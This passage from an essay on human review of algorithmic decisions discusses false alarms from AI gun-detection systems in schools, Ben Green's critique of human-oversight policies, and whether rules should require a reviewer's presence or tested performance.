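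Courts may change behaviour sooner. The students in the Kenwood lawsuit allege that school officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The suit also tests whether a vendor can be liable for a false alarm (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). If vendors can be liable, they will bear more of the harm from false alarms and have more reason to pay for review. But the reviewers at Kenwood correctly cancelled the alert, so a ruling would do the most good if it also made vendors and schools responsible for what happens after a cancellation.

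### Can a rule requiring review do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect. He found that they follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can reassure the public that a person will check every decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

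Gun detection partly fits this argument. A school could hardly use software that raised 1,000 false alarms a month if nobody filtered them, so the promise of human review makes the system acceptable. That promise is fair if reviewers do filter the alarms, but otherwise parents have agreed to the system based on a false description of it.

Much of the evidence that people are poor overseers comes from simplified tasks, which weakens Green's first claim. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. Full-time reviewers may do better than the people in these experiments. The hospital watchers in Baltimore seemed to, but nobody tested whether they would have caught a real emergency.

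Removing a human review requirement could also be worse than keeping an imperfect one. Michigan's computer-only fraud findings were less likely to hold up than those that had gone to an investigator, which is weak evidence that investigators helped.

The criticism that human review legitimises bad systems is harder to answer, because it can be true even when reviewers do their jobs well. Robodebt's manual version suggests that requiring a person to approve each debt would have made the scheme look more careful without making it lawful. Similarly, the people who review a gun detector's alerts cannot decide whether a school should have the detector.

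Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review both before an agency could adopt the system. This process would catch a scheme like Robodebt earlier than case-by-case review could, if the public reviewers had access to the legal advice. But it would take time, and a school district that buys a camera system from a catalogue may have nobody able to judge the evidence.

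### Requiring a person or requiring performance

Green's demand for evidence draws attention to a difference between the rules. Some require only that a person be present, while others require proof that the person can do the job:

| Rule | Practice or training required | Performance test required |
|---|---|---|
| ALEC's model bill on gun detection | "Highly trained" analysts, with no standard | None |
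| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Necessary training, amount unspecified | None specified |
| US landing rule for airline pilots | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | None in this rule |
| US rules for reactor operators | Minimum shifts every quarter | Annual operating test |
| EU rules for airport baggage screening | Recurrent training | Minimum score on planted threats |

A rule that requires only that a person be assigned to review alerts is easy to enforce, since an inspector can look at the staff list. It also protects review from being cut altogether, which matters when the organisation does not bear the harm from false alarms. But an organisation under pressure to save money can obey the rule and still make review nominal, by giving one person ten times as many alerts.

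A performance rule makes that kind of weakening visible, because reviewers who have too little time score lower on planted cases. The organisation is then meant to hire more reviewers or send them fewer alerts. It could instead raise scores by choosing easier test cases or coaching staff to recognise them, as the fake-looking guns in airport images show. A minimum score on planted guns alone would also encourage reviewers to confirm every alert, so the rule must also limit false alarms.

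Who runs the test therefore matters. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers be independent of the team that builds or operates the machine. A gun-detection company that employs its own reviewers doesn't meet that standard, so it should at least let someone else choose the test clips.
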